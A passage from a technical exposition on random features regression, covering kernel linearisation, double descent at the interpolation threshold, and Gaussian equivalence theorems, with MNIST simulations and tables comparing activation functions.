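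Their theorem keeps the Lipschitz conditions and the bounds on the data and labels. It also requires that each neuron's output have mean 0 over the random weights at every training and test input, and that the largest singular values of the feature matrices, divided by √n, stay bounded on average. Independent Gaussian data, for example, satisfy the second condition. They also cite an earlier proof of a similar result for random Fourier features, which are the cosines and sines of random projections.

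With Gaussian weights, tanh, erf and sine satisfy the mean condition because they are odd, but ReLU, the absolute value and cosine do not. Subtracting a constant from ReLU makes it satisfy the condition only if all inputs have the same length, because the mean output of a ReLU neuron at x is ‖x‖/√(2π). The sign function has mean 0 but is not Lipschitz. Latourelle-Vigeant and Paquette still found that the formula closely matched simulations for both the sign function and erf, using synthetic data with 1,000 training samples, 1,000 test samples and 1,000 input dimensions.

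## Handwritten digits: predicted and measured error

MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, each a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels. For the common activations, the lengths and inner products of the images determine the kernel matrix K, so comparing the formulas with simulations on MNIST requires no fitted constants.

### Sevens against nines

Louart and colleagues took 1,024 sevens and 1,024 nines and split each digit evenly between a training set of n = 1,024 images and a test set of the same size. The inputs were the p = 784 pixel values, and the labels were −1 for one digit and 1 for the other. They centred and scaled the images to approximate the theorem's assumption that the data matrix has bounded singular values. The network had d = 512 neurons with standard Gaussian first-layer weights. For a range of ridge penalties γ, they compared the predicted errors with measured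 errors averaged over 100 draws of W.

The reported match between predicted and measured error was perfect for three Lipschitz activations, in both training and testing. It was slightly less close for activations that jump or have unbounded slope, which the theorem does not cover, and their errors were generally higher. The theorem allows the training error to deviate from its limit by roughly 1/√n, about 0.03 here, times an unknown constant, so the agreement was better than the theory guarantees. These simulations were also the main evidence for the test formula, which was then still a conjecture. The curves are averages over 100 draws, so they do not show how much a single network's error differs from the prediction.

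Computing the theoretical curves was 100 to 500 times faster than simulating them. After the eigenvalue decomposition of K, the training error requires only vector operations, and the test error requires one more change of basis. The simulation builds a new Gram matrix for each of the 100 draws, which probably explains much of the difference. Louart and colleagues suggest using the formulas to choose γ. This still requires a labelled validation set, because the test formula contains the test labels.

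### Why the test error peaks at d = n

Liao and Mahoney varied the width, which the first experiment kept fixed. They used ReLU networks, 1,024 training images of the digits 1 and 2, and 1,024 test images, and compared theory with averages over 30 runs for γ = 0.1 and γ = 10⁻⁵. As γ goes to 0, the predicted test error diverges at d = n, here 1,024 neurons. Neither of the two 2023 proofs covers this test-error formula for ReLU, so simulations are again needed to check it.

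The peak comes from B, the limit of the squared length of the fitted output weights. In the test error, B multiplies R, the error in estimating a neuron's test outputs from its training outputs. The denominator of B is d − tr P², where P = K(K + κI)⁻¹ and κ is the effective ridge. Liao and Mahoney write the same denominator as d − tr(K̃Q̃K̃Q̃), with K̃ = (d/n)K/(1 + δ).

Suppose that K is invertible and that κ is small compared with its eigenvalues, and write T for tr K⁻¹. Then tr P is approximately n − κT, and tr P² is approximately n − 2κT. The equation for κ, which was nγ = κ(d − tr P), becomes a quadratic:

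nγ = κ(d − n) + κ²T.

Solving it for κ and substituting the positive root into the denominator gives

B ≈ yᵀK⁻¹y / √((d − n)² + 4nγT).

With no ridge, the denominator is |d − n|, which is zero at d = n, and B grows at the same rate as d approaches n from either side. For d > n, the test error in the ridgeless limit is exactly that of kernel regression without a ridge, plus R·yᵀK⁻¹y/(d − n).

The activation φ enters this expression through K, which determines yᵀK⁻¹y, T and R. These quantities control the height and width of the peak, but not its position. The peak occurs at d = n whatever the activation, because an exact fit must satisfy n equations with d output weights. Multiplying φ by a constant doesn't change the height of the ridgeless peak, because it multiplies R and divides yᵀK⁻¹y by the same factor.

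A positive ridge keeps the denominator away from 0. At d = n, B is then about yᵀK⁻¹y/(2√(nγT)), so lowering γ from 0.1 to 10⁻⁵ would raise B by a factor of 100 if the approximation held over that whole range. In the earlier example, where K = I and the test inputs are orthogonal to the training inputs, the exact test error at d = n is 2.1 for γ = 0.1 and 158.6 for γ = 10⁻⁵. For real images, the eigenvalues of K differ widely, and the smallest ones dominate T. A given ridge therefore flattens the peak more for an activation whose kernel matrix has very small eigenvalues.

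In linear regression on the inputs, the peak came entirely from noise in the labels. A random features model can have a peak even without label noise, because yᵀK⁻¹y is positive unless all the labels are 0.

At d = n, δ diverges like 1/√γ as γ goes to 0, so γδ goes to 0. Liao and Mahoney attribute the singularity to the divergence of both δ and the limit of γδ, but the solution of their equation for that limit is also 0.

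### Cases without a peak

Liao and Mahoney point out that the test error has no peak if the test data are the same as the training data. Then R shrinks like κ² near the threshold while B grows only like 1/κ, so their product goes to 0. R is also small if the test images nearly duplicate training images. The test error diverges only if the kernel values of the test images differ enough, relative to γ, from those of the training images.

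Liao and Mahoney also state that the peak occurs regardless of the activation function. But their theorem assumes a positive definite K, which rules out the linear activation when n exceeds p. A linear network trained on 1,024 images of 784 pixels never reaches an interpolation threshold.

For ReLU, K is invertible as long as no two training images are multiples of each other. A neuron's output on image xᵢ, as a function of the weight vector w, has a kink along the plane w·xᵢ = 0. Each image has its own plane, so no linear combination of the outputs on the other images can reproduce this kink. The outputs on the n images are therefore linearly independent functions of w, and K has full rank.

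### Cosines and sines of random frequencies

Random Fourier features use m random weight vectors w, each of which gives two features, cos(w·x) and sin(w·x). The Gram matrix of these features converges to the Gaussian kernel matrix when m alone goes to infinity, but not in the proportional regime, which Liao, Couillet and Mahoney (2020) study in *A Random Matrix Analysis of Random Fourier Features*. They find two phases of learning and derive the double descent curve from the transition between them.

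The leave-one-out argument shows what replaces the Gaussian kernel. Removing one frequency removes two features, a cosine and a sine. For Gaussian weights the average of cos(w·a)sin(w·b) is 0, since the product changes sign when w does. The two features therefore get separate damping factors, and the equivalent is

Q̃ = ((m/n)[K_cos/(1 + δ_cos) + K_sin/(1 + δ_sin)] + γI)⁻¹,

with δ_cos = tr(K_cos Q̃)/n and δ_sin = tr(K_sin Q̃)/n. In the Gaussian kernel the two parts have equal weights, but here the weights generally differ. Changing the ridge of a Gaussian kernel regression cannot reproduce this.

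To locate the threshold, multiply Q̃ by its inverse and take the trace:

m[δ_cos/(1 + δ_cos) + δ_sin/(1 + δ_sin)] + γ tr Q̃ = n.

If the network can fit the data exactly, the term γ tr Q̃ goes to 0 as γ does, and the bracket must then equal n/m. Each fraction in the bracket is less than 1, so this requires n < 2m. The threshold is therefore 2m = n, which agrees with the rule d = n because m frequencies supply 2m features. With 1,024 training images, the threshold is 512 frequencies.

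### From a few hundred neurons to infinitely many

Louart and colleagues also varied the width in their task with sevens and nines, using ReLU and 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 neurons. They again used 1,024 training images, so the width of 1,024 lies exactly at the interpolation threshold. As the width grew, the training error went to 0, while the test error levelled off at a positive value that depended less and less on γ. When the number of neurons was at most the number of training images, a very small γ made the test error much larger.

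As the width d grows, the test error approaches that of kernel regression with no ridge, as the formula predicts. Without a ridge, the excess over this limit is proportional to 1/(d − n) once d exceeds n, so doubling the width from 2,048 to 4,096 cuts the excess to a third. Adding neurons does not remove the remaining error, which depends on the images, their labels and the kernel of φ.

When γ is fixed, the ridge loses its effect as the network widens because the effective ridge, about γn/d for a very wide network, goes to 0. If γ instead grows in proportion to d, the limit is kernel ridge regression with a positive ridge, and the choice of penalty still matters at any width.

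### The first correction to the infinite-width limit

Kim (2026), in *Loop Corrections in Random Feature Models*, studies this second limit, in which the number of neurons goes to infinity while γn/d and the training set stay fixed. Because the training set is fixed, this is not the proportional regime. Let Δ be the deviation of ΦᵀΦ/d from its mean. Δ averages to 0, but the errors depend on the inverse of ΦᵀΦ/d + (γn/d)I, and the average of an inverse differs from the inverse of the average. Expanding the inverse to second order in Δ gives a correction of order 1/d, which depends on the covariances between the entries of Δ. Kim bounds the remainder by a constant times d^(−3/2).

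The deterministic equivalent already contains part of this correction. For a wide network, the equation for κ gives

κ ≈ (γn/d)(1 + tr P/d),

so the finite width slightly increases the effective ridge. In Kim's expansion, the same change in the mean resolvent results from replacing the quadratic form sᵀAs, where s holds one neuron's outputs on the training samples, by its mean. This replacement is accurate when n is large. With few training samples the quadratic form fluctuates, and the covariances account for the difference.

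Kim tested the correction on one-dimensional inputs, with 32 training points, widths from 256 to 2,048 and 6,000 draws of the hidden layers. The targets were a sine, a cubic polynomial and |x|, and the activations were tanh and ReLU. With an infinite-width ridge γn/d of 0.1, Kim compared predictions of the training error, the test error and the gap between them in 126 cases. The correction reduced the discrepancy by a factor of at least 10.7 in every case, with a median factor of 72.4, on a conservative estimate.

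The correction to the test error requires more information than the correction to the training error. Suppose two networks have identical features at all training points but differ at one other input, where the first network's features are all zero and the second's equal its features at a training point. The correction to the training error is the same for both networks, but the correction to the test error generally differs. In Kim's simulations, a correction that used only the covariances among training points moved the predicted test error in the wrong direction and left a discrepancy 2.6 to 4.1 times as large as with no correction.

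The expansion is accurate only if the deviation Δ is still small after multiplication by the inverse of K + (γn/d)I, which magnifies Δ in directions where K has small eigenvalues. A large width alone does not guarantee this. For ReLU networks fitted to |x|, the median relative discrepancy in the test error after the correction was 8.3% at an infinite-width ridge of 0.005 and less than 0.004% at a ridge of 0.5.

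### Training on altered copies of the images

Practitioners often use data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, for example with noise or missing pixels. An altered copy depends on its original, so the training samples are no longer independent. Morisset, Durmus and Hardy (2026), in *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation*, derive a deterministic equivalent for the test error in this case. They treat the images as random and allow any hidden layers that stay fixed during training, provided the features are Lipschitz functions of the input.

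Their fit minimises a weighted average of two losses plus the usual ridge penalty. The loss on the original images has weight 1 − α, and the average loss over all altered copies has weight α. If the alterations leave the labels and the average features of each image unchanged, the total penalty is

γ‖β‖² + αβᵀΛβ,

where Λ is the covariance of an image's features under the alterations, averaged over the training images. Augmentation therefore acts as a ridge whose strength depends on direction. It helps if Λ is large in directions that carry little information about the labels, and it can hurt if Λ is large in directions that the prediction needs.

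Morisset and colleagues tested the theory on MNIST by removing the central 5-by-5 patch of each image and predicting its 25 pixels from the other 759. They set γ = 0.001 and varied the number of training images and α, which went up to 0.75. In one scheme they added Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.25 to every visible pixel, in another they set each pixel to 0 with probability 0.15, and in a third they replaced the dropped pixels with noise. For regression directly on the pixels, the first scheme is equivalent to ordinary ridge regression with a penalty of γ + 0.0625α, which ranges from 0.017 to 0.048 for the three positive values of α. Setting pixels to 0 penalises bright pixels more than dark ones and shrinks the average input.

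All three schemes lowered the test error when training images were scarce, mostly by reducing variance, and the bias rose only a little. For regression on the pixels, theory and simulation were nearly indistinguishable. With a nonlinear feature map they still agreed well, but the discrepancy became more visible near the peak of the error curve.

The error bound that Morisset and colleagues prove cannot explain such close agreement. It scales as γ^(−9/2)/√n, which at γ = 0.001 is about 10¹¹ even with all 60,000 MNIST training images. Their formula requires averages over the whole population of images, which they estimated from the full training set before drawing smaller samples. They note that practitioners therefore cannot yet use the formula to predict whether a particular augmentation will help on a limited data set.

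## Unstructured data: the activation reduced to a few numbers

For the MNIST images, the error formulas required the whole kernel matrix K, which depends on the whole curve of the activation φ. Much less of φ matters when the inputs have no structure. If the n training inputs are drawn independently and uniformly from the unit sphere in p dimensions, with n and p large and comparable, and the first-layer weights are standard Gaussian, then a few averages of φ determine K.

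### The kernel matrix of nearly orthogonal inputs

Every input has length 1, so w·x is a standard Gaussian variable for every sample. The Hermite expansion then gives the entries of K exactly:

K_ij = Σ a_k²(x_i·x_j)^k, summed over k = 0, 1, 2, ….

Two different inputs have an inner product of order 1/√p. For p = 1,000, it is typically about 0.03, its square about 0.001 and its cube about 0.00003. But K has n² entries, and many small entries can together produce a large eigenvalue. The relevant measure is therefore the operator norm, which for a symmetric matrix is the largest absolute eigenvalue and can be as large as n times the largest absolute entry.

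Powers of three and above have off-diagonal entries of order p^(−3/2) or less. Even if none of these entries cancelled, their norm would be of order n·p^(−3/2), or about 1/√p up to logarithms, so they vanish in the limit. The linear entries x_i·x_j are much larger, but they have random signs and largely cancel, so the eigenvalues of XᵀX stay of order 1 and the linear term remains.

The squares (x_i·x_j)² are all positive, so they do not cancel. Their mean is 1/p, and the constant matrix with entries 1/p has an eigenvalue n/p, which does not vanish. The deviations from the mean have both signs, and the matrix they form has a norm of order only 1/√p. The quadratic term therefore adds only a constant shift of a₂²/p to the off-diagonal entries.

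On the diagonal, x_i·x_i = 1, so every power contributes fully and the entry is E[φ(ξ)²]. The constant and linear terms already supply a₀² and a₁² of this total, which leaves the residual r. Altogether,

K ≈ a₁²XᵀX + rI + (a₀² + a₂²/p)11ᵀ,

where 1 is the vector of n ones. The error has an operator norm of order 1/√p. Liao and Mahoney prove this version, and they point out its surprising consequence: apart from a shift and a change of scale, the eigenvalue distribution of K is the same for every activation with a linear part.

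The shift a₂²/p comes from the lengths of the weight vectors. For Gaussian weights, ‖w‖²/p has mean 1 and variance 2/p, so some neurons have slightly longer weight vectors and therefore larger inputs. If φ has a quadratic part, these larger inputs raise or lower the neuron's average output on all samples at once. If every weight vector had length exactly √p, the shift would disappear.

El Karoui (2010), in *The spectrum of kernel random matrices*, proved the linearisation before it was used for neural networks. The proof covers kernels f(x_i·x_j), where f is smooth near 0 and near the typical squared length of an input. The inputs may have any covariance matrix of bounded norm, provided that each input is a linear transformation of independent entries with slightly more than four finite moments. If the typical squared length is 1, the linear term has coefficient f′(0) and the identity has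 coefficient f(1) − f(0) − f′(0). Here f(0) = a₀², f′(0) = a₁² and f(1) = E[φ(ξ)²], so the coefficient of the identity is r.

The quadratic term was the hardest part of El Karoui's proof. The sum of the squared deviations of its entries from their mean does not vanish, so the simple bound this sum gives on the norm is not enough. El Karoui instead showed that the trace of the fourth power of the matrix of deviations goes to 0, which forces every eigenvalue to 0.

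Because the approximation holds in operator norm, it applies to each eigenvalue and to the eigenvectors of any eigenvalue that stays separated from the rest. For inputs of this kind, the kernel matrix contains essentially only linear structure, even though people often use kernel methods to find nonlinear structure. El Karoui warns that the argument depends on the geometry of such inputs, which lie close to a sphere and are almost orthogonal. Real data may not have this geometry. For example, two images of the same handwritten digit overlap heavily.

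### Four activations compared

The coefficients follow from one-dimensional Gaussian integrals. For ReLU, one can also read them off the closed-form kernel, which expands for small ρ as 1/(2π) + ρ/4 + ρ²/(4π) + ….

| Activation | a₀ | a₁ | a₂ | r | r/a₁² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.399 | 0.500 | 0.282 | 0.091 | 0.363 |
| tanh | 0 | 0.606 | 0 | 0.027 | 0.075 |
| Sign | 0 | 0.798 | 0 | 0.363 | 0.571 |
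| Absolute value | 0.798 | 0 | 0.564 | 0.363 | infinite |

Odd functions have a₀ = a₂ = 0. For ReLU, the quadratic part accounts for 0.080 of the 0.091 residual. The sign function's jump causes no difficulty here, because the Hermite expansion requires only a finite mean square and all inputs have exactly the same length.

The last column has a direct meaning for regression. Apart from the constant terms, which act as an intercept, adding the effective ridge κ to K gives

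K + κI ≈ a₁²[XᵀX + ((r + κ)/a₁²)I].

Kernel ridge regression with φ is therefore linear ridge regression with the penalty (r + κ)/a₁² added to XᵀX. If the network becomes infinitely wide and γ stays fixed, κ goes to 0 and the penalty falls to r/a₁². The nonlinearity of φ thus regularises the fit on its own, with a penalty about five times as large for ReLU as for tanh.

### The spectrum for ReLU

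When there are four times as many input dimensions as samples (n/p = 1/4), the eigenvalues of XᵀX follow the Marchenko–Pastur law between (1 − ½)² = 0.25 and (1 + ½)² = 2.25. For ReLU, the approximation multiplies these eigenvalues by a₁² = 0.25 and adds r = 0.091, so the bulk of the spectrum of K runs from about 0.15 to 0.65.

One eigenvalue lies far outside the bulk. The constant part of ReLU adds a₀² = 0.159 to every entry, which creates an eigenvalue of about 0.159n, or 159 for a thousand samples. Its eigenvector is nearly the vector of ones, so it concerns only the average label. The bulk has mean 0.341 and the outlier adds 0.159 to the average over all n eigenvalues, so the overall average is 0.5, which matches E[φ(ξ)²].

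With more samples than dimensions, XᵀX has n − p eigenvalues equal to 0, and K has n − p eigenvalues close to r. For n = 2p, half of the eigenvalues of K are near 0.091 for ReLU and near 0.027 for tanh. For a linear activation, r = 0 and K is singular. The residual r therefore allows a wide network to fit more samples than the input has dimensions.

### An activation with no linear part

If a₁ = 0, K is a multiple of the identity plus a constant, and the kernel values between a new input and the training inputs are nearly constant. So if the labels are a linear function of the inputs with mean square 1, the network's average prediction is close to 0 at any new input.

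Shifting and scaling the absolute value so that a₀ = 0 and r = 1 gives the earlier example with K = I, where the test error is always higher than the error from predicting 0 everywhere.

For an even activation such as the absolute value, symmetry gives the same conclusion at any size, because the hidden-layer outputs are the same for x and −x while a linear target takes opposite values. The argument from K covers more functions, since a₁ = 0 also holds for some odd functions, such as t³ − 3t. In the proportional regime, this cubic does no better on a linear target than the absolute value does. Finding how the test error on a linear target depends on a₁ and r in general requires a separate calculation.

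### Noise in place of the nonlinearity

The same decomposition applies to the hidden-layer outputs themselves. For neuron j and sample i,

φ(w_j·x_i) ≈ a₀ + a₁w_j·x_i + √r z_ij,

where the z_ij are independent standard Gaussian variables. This is the linear equivalent of the network. The two sides are not close entry by entry, because the true residual φ(t) − a₀ − a₁t is a fixed function of t and contains no randomness of its own. But it has mean 0 and variance r, it is uncorrelated with t, and the residuals of two different neurons on the same input have a correlation of only about 1/p. Replacing it with noise changes individual outputs but not the averages that enter the eigenvalue distribution.

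The noise also explains how a network can memorise labels that it has not learned to predict. Across the d neurons, each sample has its own pattern of noise, almost orthogonal to those of other samples. The output weights can use this pattern to correct the fit at that sample, but the correction does not carry over to new inputs.

A claim of equivalence has to specify which quantities agree. Equality of eigenvalue distributions and equality of errors are different statements with different proofs.

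### What is proved about eigenvalues

With random inputs, the Gram matrix ΦᵀΦ/n is random through both W and X. The deterministic equivalent for fixed data still gives its spectrum if we insert the linearised kernel. Let q be the limit of tr Q/n. Multiplying the equivalent Q̃ by its inverse and taking the trace gives

γq = 1 − (d/n)δ/(1 + δ).

The other equation comes from δ = tr(KQ̃)/n. The identity part of K contributes rq. The matrix XᵀX is a sum of p products, one for each input coordinate, and we can remove these coordinates one at a time, just as we removed neurons. The Sherman–Morrison formula then gives

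δ = q[r + a₁²/(1 + (d/p)a₁²q/(1 + δ))].

The constant terms have rank one and do not affect the limit, which depends on the activation only through a₁² and r. Eliminating q gives a quartic equation for δ. The equation becomes cubic if φ is linear. If a₁ = 0, it becomes quadratic and describes the Marchenko–Pastur law.

Pennington and Worah (2017), in *Nonlinear random matrix theory for deep learning*, first derived an equivalent quartic equation, for Gaussian inputs and weights and activations with a₀ = 0. They worked with moments, the averages of powers of the eigenvalues. The k-th moment is a sum over closed cycles of 2k entries of Φ. In the limit, only cycles that split into smaller cycles joined at single points contribute. A smaller cycle of length two is the square of one entry and contributes E[φ(ξ)²]. In a longer one, the entries are all different and only weakly correlated, so to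 leading order only their linear parts matter, and a cycle of length 2m contributes a₁^(2m). The moments therefore depend on φ only through E[φ(ξ)²] and a₁².

Pennington and Worah used the equation to calculate the training error on random labels, a test of pure memorisation. For such labels the error is γ² times the average of tr Q²/n, so the eigenvalues are enough to calculate it. At a fixed penalty, they found a lower training error for activations with a smaller linear part. The next table comes from solving the two equations above for n = 2p, d = 2n and γ = 0.1. Each activation is shifted and scaled to mean 0 and mean square 1, and the labels have mean square 1.

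| Activation | Linear share of the variance | Training error on random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 0.503 |
| tanh | 0.930 | 0.158 |
| ReLU | 0.733 | 0.045 |
| Sign | 0.637 | 0.032 |
| Absolute value | 0 | 0.012 |

Pennington and Worah suggested that this finding could guide the design of activation functions. Using it this way is risky because the absolute value, which memorises best, cannot learn a linear target at all.

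They also noticed that if a₁ = 0 and d = p, the matrix φ(WX) has the same distribution of singular values as X, up to scale. They conjectured that this holds through any number of layers, and suggested that such activations might make training easier. Although the two eigenvalue distributions are identical, regression on X can learn a linear target and regression on φ(WX) cannot, because the eigenvectors differ and the distribution does not describe them.

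In *Eigenvalue distribution of some nonlinear models of random matrices*, Benigni and Péché (2019) proved the quartic equation without assuming that the inputs or weights are Gaussian. The entries of each matrix must be independent with mean 0 and have tails that decay fast enough, so the weights can be uniformly distributed, for example. With unstructured inputs, only the variance of the weights matters, because w·x is a sum of many independent terms of comparable size and is nearly Gaussian whatever distribution those terms have.

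Their theorem requires φ to be real-analytic, so it covers tanh and softplus (a smooth version of ReLU) but not ReLU. The derivation from the deterministic equivalent covers ReLU but restricts the distribution of the weights more.

Benigni and Péché also confirmed the conjecture about several layers for bounded analytic activations with a₁ = 0, such as the cosine minus its mean. If the outputs are rescaled at each layer, the spectrum after any fixed number of layers is a Marchenko–Pastur law whose ratio is the width of the last layer divided by n, so it does not depend on the earlier layers.

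In the same year, Sandrine Péché showed that the quartic equation describes exactly the linear equivalent, a product of two Gaussian matrices plus an independent noise matrix. Dabo and Male (2024), in *A traffic approach for profiled Pennington-Worah matrices*, restate this result and a later one on outliers. If the entries of W and X have third moment 0, one must add an explicit rank-two matrix to the linear equivalent to obtain the eigenvalues outside the bulk as well. One would expect rank two from the argument about lengths, since both the weight vectors and the inputs vary in length here.

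Dabo and Male extend the equivalence, for odd polynomial activations, to matrices whose entries have different variances, as the pixels of an image do. The standard deviation of a neuron's input then depends on the neuron and the sample, so there is no longer a single a₁ and r. Each entry of Φ has its own linear coefficient and noise variance, computed by averaging over a Gaussian variable with the standard deviation of that entry's input.

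### What is proved about errors

For ridge regression, the linearised kernel determines the limiting training error. When γ is positive, this error is a smooth function of K, so approximating K to within order 1/√p in operator norm doesn't change the limit, for any bounded labels. The test error also depends on the kernel values between a new input and the n training inputs. The nonlinear part of each value is small, but the prediction sums n of them, and the sum can affect the test error when the labels depend on the quadratic part of the inputs.

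For other losses, the spectrum is not enough to predict even the training error. The logistic loss, common in classification, has no closed-form minimiser, and its errors are not simple functions of the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the feature matrix. Hu and Lu (2020), in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, proved Gaussian equivalence for such cases. They compared two fits with the same labels, one using the true features φ(Wx) and the other using the linear equivalent with fresh noise for each sample. In the proportional regime, the two training errors have the same limit.

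Their inputs and weights are Gaussian, and the labels are a possibly nonlinear function of one projection of the input. The loss must be convex and three times differentiable, which includes the squared and logistic losses but not the hinge loss of support vector machines. The penalty must be strongly convex, which excludes the ridgeless limit. The activation must be odd and have three bounded derivatives, which is true only of tanh among the four activations compared above.

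The proof replaces the true features with their Gaussian counterparts one sample at a time. Each exchange affects the fit through the output βᵀφ(Wx) on that sample, where β is fitted to the other samples and is therefore independent of x. This output is a weighted sum of many weakly dependent terms. Hu and Lu prove a central limit theorem for it, jointly with the projection that determines the label, provided that no single output weight dominates. Each exchange then changes the minimum of the training objective so little that all n exchanges together have no effect on it in the limit.

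In the Gaussian model, given W and β, the test error depends only on the variance of the network's output on new inputs and the covariance of that output with the projection that determines the label. Hu and Lu add small multiples of two corresponding expressions in β to the training objective. The derivative of the modified objective's minimum with respect to each multiple gives the value of that expression at the fitted weights. Since this minimum is the same for both models, the variance and covariance are the same too, and so are the test errors. This step assumes that the modified objective's minimum in the Gaussian model has a limit with the necessary derivatives, and that the limiting variance is not 0.

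Hu and Lu's proof requires an odd activation, but they expect the result to hold without this requirement. They ran simulations with 200 input dimensions and 600 samples, averaged over 100 trials, using ReLU with the squared loss and tanh with the logistic loss. In both cases, the training and test errors were already very close to those of the equivalent linear Gaussian model. ReLU is not odd, so the theorem does not cover it and the evidence for it here comes from simulation.

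This form of Gaussian equivalence also depends on the proportional regime. Non-universal behavior can appear when the number of samples grows as the square of the dimension. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (2025) studies this setting.

### Correlated entries and complex numbers

Two papers from 2026 extend the results on eigenvalues. In *Spectral Universality for Matrices with Non-Linear Correlated Entries*, Banna, Dabo and Merlevède (2026) study matrices whose entries are bounded nonlinear functions of independent random variables, where nearby entries may share some of these variables. If the dependence decays exponentially with the distance between entries, the whole spectrum, including eigenvalues outside the bulk, is close to that of a Gaussian matrix with the same covariances. The bound on the distance between the two spectra shrinks slowly, roughly as n^(−1/6),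 so this factor is still 0.1 with a million samples.

One of their examples is a convolutional network, in which each neuron applies the same short filter to a different stretch of the input. The filters are fixed and the inputs are random. Neighbouring neurons share most of their inputs, so their correlation does not shrink as the network grows, and the argument for dropping the higher powers of the correlation does not apply. One can still replace the outputs with Gaussian variables, but their covariances depend on properties of the activation besides a₁ and r.

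Complex-valued networks, used for signals with a phase such as radio waves, keep the simple form but need more coefficients. A complex activation can respond to its input h and also to the complex conjugate h̄. Taking the real part is an example, since Re h = (h + h̄)/2. The equivalent that Kanazawa (2026), in *Widely Linear Gaussian Equivalence for Complex Random Features*, proposes is

φ(h) ≈ μ + c₁h + c₂h̄ + z.

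Here μ is the mean output, c₁ and c₂ replace a₁, and z is complex Gaussian noise. Describing the noise requires both its variance E|z|² and its pseudo-variance E[z²], because its real and imaginary parts may differ in size or be correlated. The complex case therefore has five coefficients where the real case has three. All but the variance are complex, so the five amount to nine real numbers.

Kanazawa proves that the expected eigenvalue distributions agree in the limit, under a condition that gives each neuron's input zero pseudo-variance. The equivalence is a conjecture for training and test errors.

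Some common activations need fewer coefficients. Split-ReLU applies ReLU separately to the real and imaginary parts, and Kanazawa shows that it has c₁ = ½ and c₂ = 0. If the neuron's input has variance 1 and pseudo-variance 0, the formulas also give noise with variance 0.091 and pseudo-variance 0. Apart from the mean, these values match those of real ReLU. An activation with real outputs, however, responds equally strongly to h and h̄ if it has a linear part, and its spectrum generally satisfies an equation of degree six instead of four.

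## A noisy linear target: exact test error and the best activation

In the proportional regime, a network whose activation has a₁ = 0 learns nothing about a linear target. Otherwise, the test error depends on the size of a₁ relative to the residual r. Mei and Montanari (2020) proved a formula for this error in *The generalization error of random features regression* that holds at any ratio of samples, neurons and input dimensions.

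### The setting and its equations

The inputs are uniformly distributed on the unit sphere in p dimensions, and the neurons' weight vectors are uniform on the sphere of radius √p. The labels are

y = √p β∗·x + g(x) + ε,

where the noise ε has variance σ² and the linear part has mean square ‖β∗‖². The function g is optional. It is a random nonlinear function with mean square s² and no constant or linear part, for example a random quadratic form. The test error measures the squared distance from √p β∗·x + g(x), so it leaves out the noise in new labels. The activation φ and its derivative may grow at most exponentially, which admits ReLU but not the sign function.

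Let ζ = a₁/√r and u = √(γn/(pr)). The limit depends on the two positive numbers that solve

ν₁ = (d/p) / (u + ν₂ + ζ²ν₂/(1 + ζ²ν₁ν₂)),

ν₂ = (n/p) / (u + ν₁ + ζ²ν₁/(1 + ζ²ν₁ν₂)).

Mei and Montanari write these equations with complex variables, which are purely imaginary at the point the theorem uses. They also define ζ as a₁/√r in one place and as a₁²/r in another, but only a₁/√r fits the equations. The activation enters only through ζ and the rescaled ridge γ/r.

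These are the equations for the spectrum of the Gram matrix in new variables: ν₂ is ur times the limit of tr Q/n, and ν₁ is (d/p)/(u(1 + δ)). One can reduce them to a single equation. Write η = ζ²ν₁ν₂. Multiplying out each equation shows that d/p − uν₁ and n/p − uν₂ both equal

T = (r/a₁²)η + η/(1 + η),

and the product of uν₁ and uν₂ then gives

γ(n/p)η/a₁² = (d/p − T)(n/p − T).

The left side rises with η and the right side falls as long as T is below both ratios, so there is exactly one solution. T is the limit of tr P/p, the number of label directions the fit uses per input dimension. It is the sum of η/(1 + η), for the directions used for the linear part of the inputs, and (r/a₁²)η, for those used for the noise-like residual of φ. On average, the network reproduces a share η/(1 + η) of the linear target.

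The limiting test error is

‖β∗‖²b + (σ² + s²)v + s²,

with a bias factor b and a variance factor v. In the theorem both are ratios of long polynomials, but in terms of η they shorten to

b = (n/p)(d/p + η²/ζ²) / ((1 + η)²D), v = (G + (d/p)h)/D,

where h = η²/(1 + η)², G = η²[1/ζ⁴ + 2/(ζ²(1 + η)²) + (1 − η)/(1 + η)³] and D = dn/p² − G − ((d + n)/p)h.

The nonlinear part g therefore acts exactly like label noise during training, and the network misses all of it at test time. A quadratic function has about p²/2 coefficients, too many to determine from a number of samples proportional to p. The theorem covers only random g, but Mei and Montanari also simulated two fixed quadratic targets and one noisy linear target, all with n = 300, p = 100 and σ² + s² = 0.5. If noise in new labels counts as error, the formula gives the same value for all three, and the simulated errors were very close to each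 other.

The proof must handle eigenvectors as well as eigenvalues, because the test error contains traces of products such as the resolvent times the feature covariance times the resolvent. Mei and Montanari build a symmetric matrix of size d + n that has five adjustable parameters and contains the features in its off-diagonal blocks. Differentiating its log-determinant with respect to these parameters gives all the traces they need. They compute the log-determinant by removing one neuron at a time, as in the earlier derivations. This time the inputs are random too, so the removed neuron's outputs depend on the same inputs as the rest of the matrix. They therefore split every input and every other weight vector into components parallel and orthogonal to the removed neuron's weight vector. The parallel components add only a low-rank correction, and the orthogonal components are nearly independent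 of the removed neuron. The same theorem holds for the linear equivalent with fresh noise, so this also proves Gaussian equivalence for ridge regression.

### A peak without label noise

As γ goes to 0, T tends to the smaller of d/p and n/p, which determines η, and the formula becomes short. Take g = 0. For d < n the error is

(‖β∗‖²/(1 + η)) · n/(n − d) + σ² · d/(n − d).

For d > n it is

E_∞ + (‖β∗‖²/(1 + η) + σ²) · n/(d − n),

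where E_∞ is the error of an infinitely wide network,

E_∞ = [(n/p)‖β∗‖² + η²σ²] / [(n/p)(1 + η)² − η²].

Both expressions diverge at d = n, even when σ² = 0. They diverge as d approaches n from below because the best combination of d random features, even with unlimited data, misses a share 1/(1 + η) of the linear target, and this missing part acts as label noise when the data set is limited. In linear regression on the inputs, the features can represent the whole target, so only actual noise produces a peak.

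The table gives the formula's values for ReLU with n = 3p and ‖β∗‖² = 1.

| d/n | σ² = 0, no ridge | σ² = 0.5, no ridge | σ² = 0.5, best ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.882 | 0.938 | 0.877 |
| 0.5 | 0.620 | 1.120 | 0.559 |
| 0.9 | 1.632 | 6.132 | 0.429 |
| 1.1 | 1.476 | 6.638 | 0.393 |
| 2 | 0.173 | 0.834 | 0.313 |
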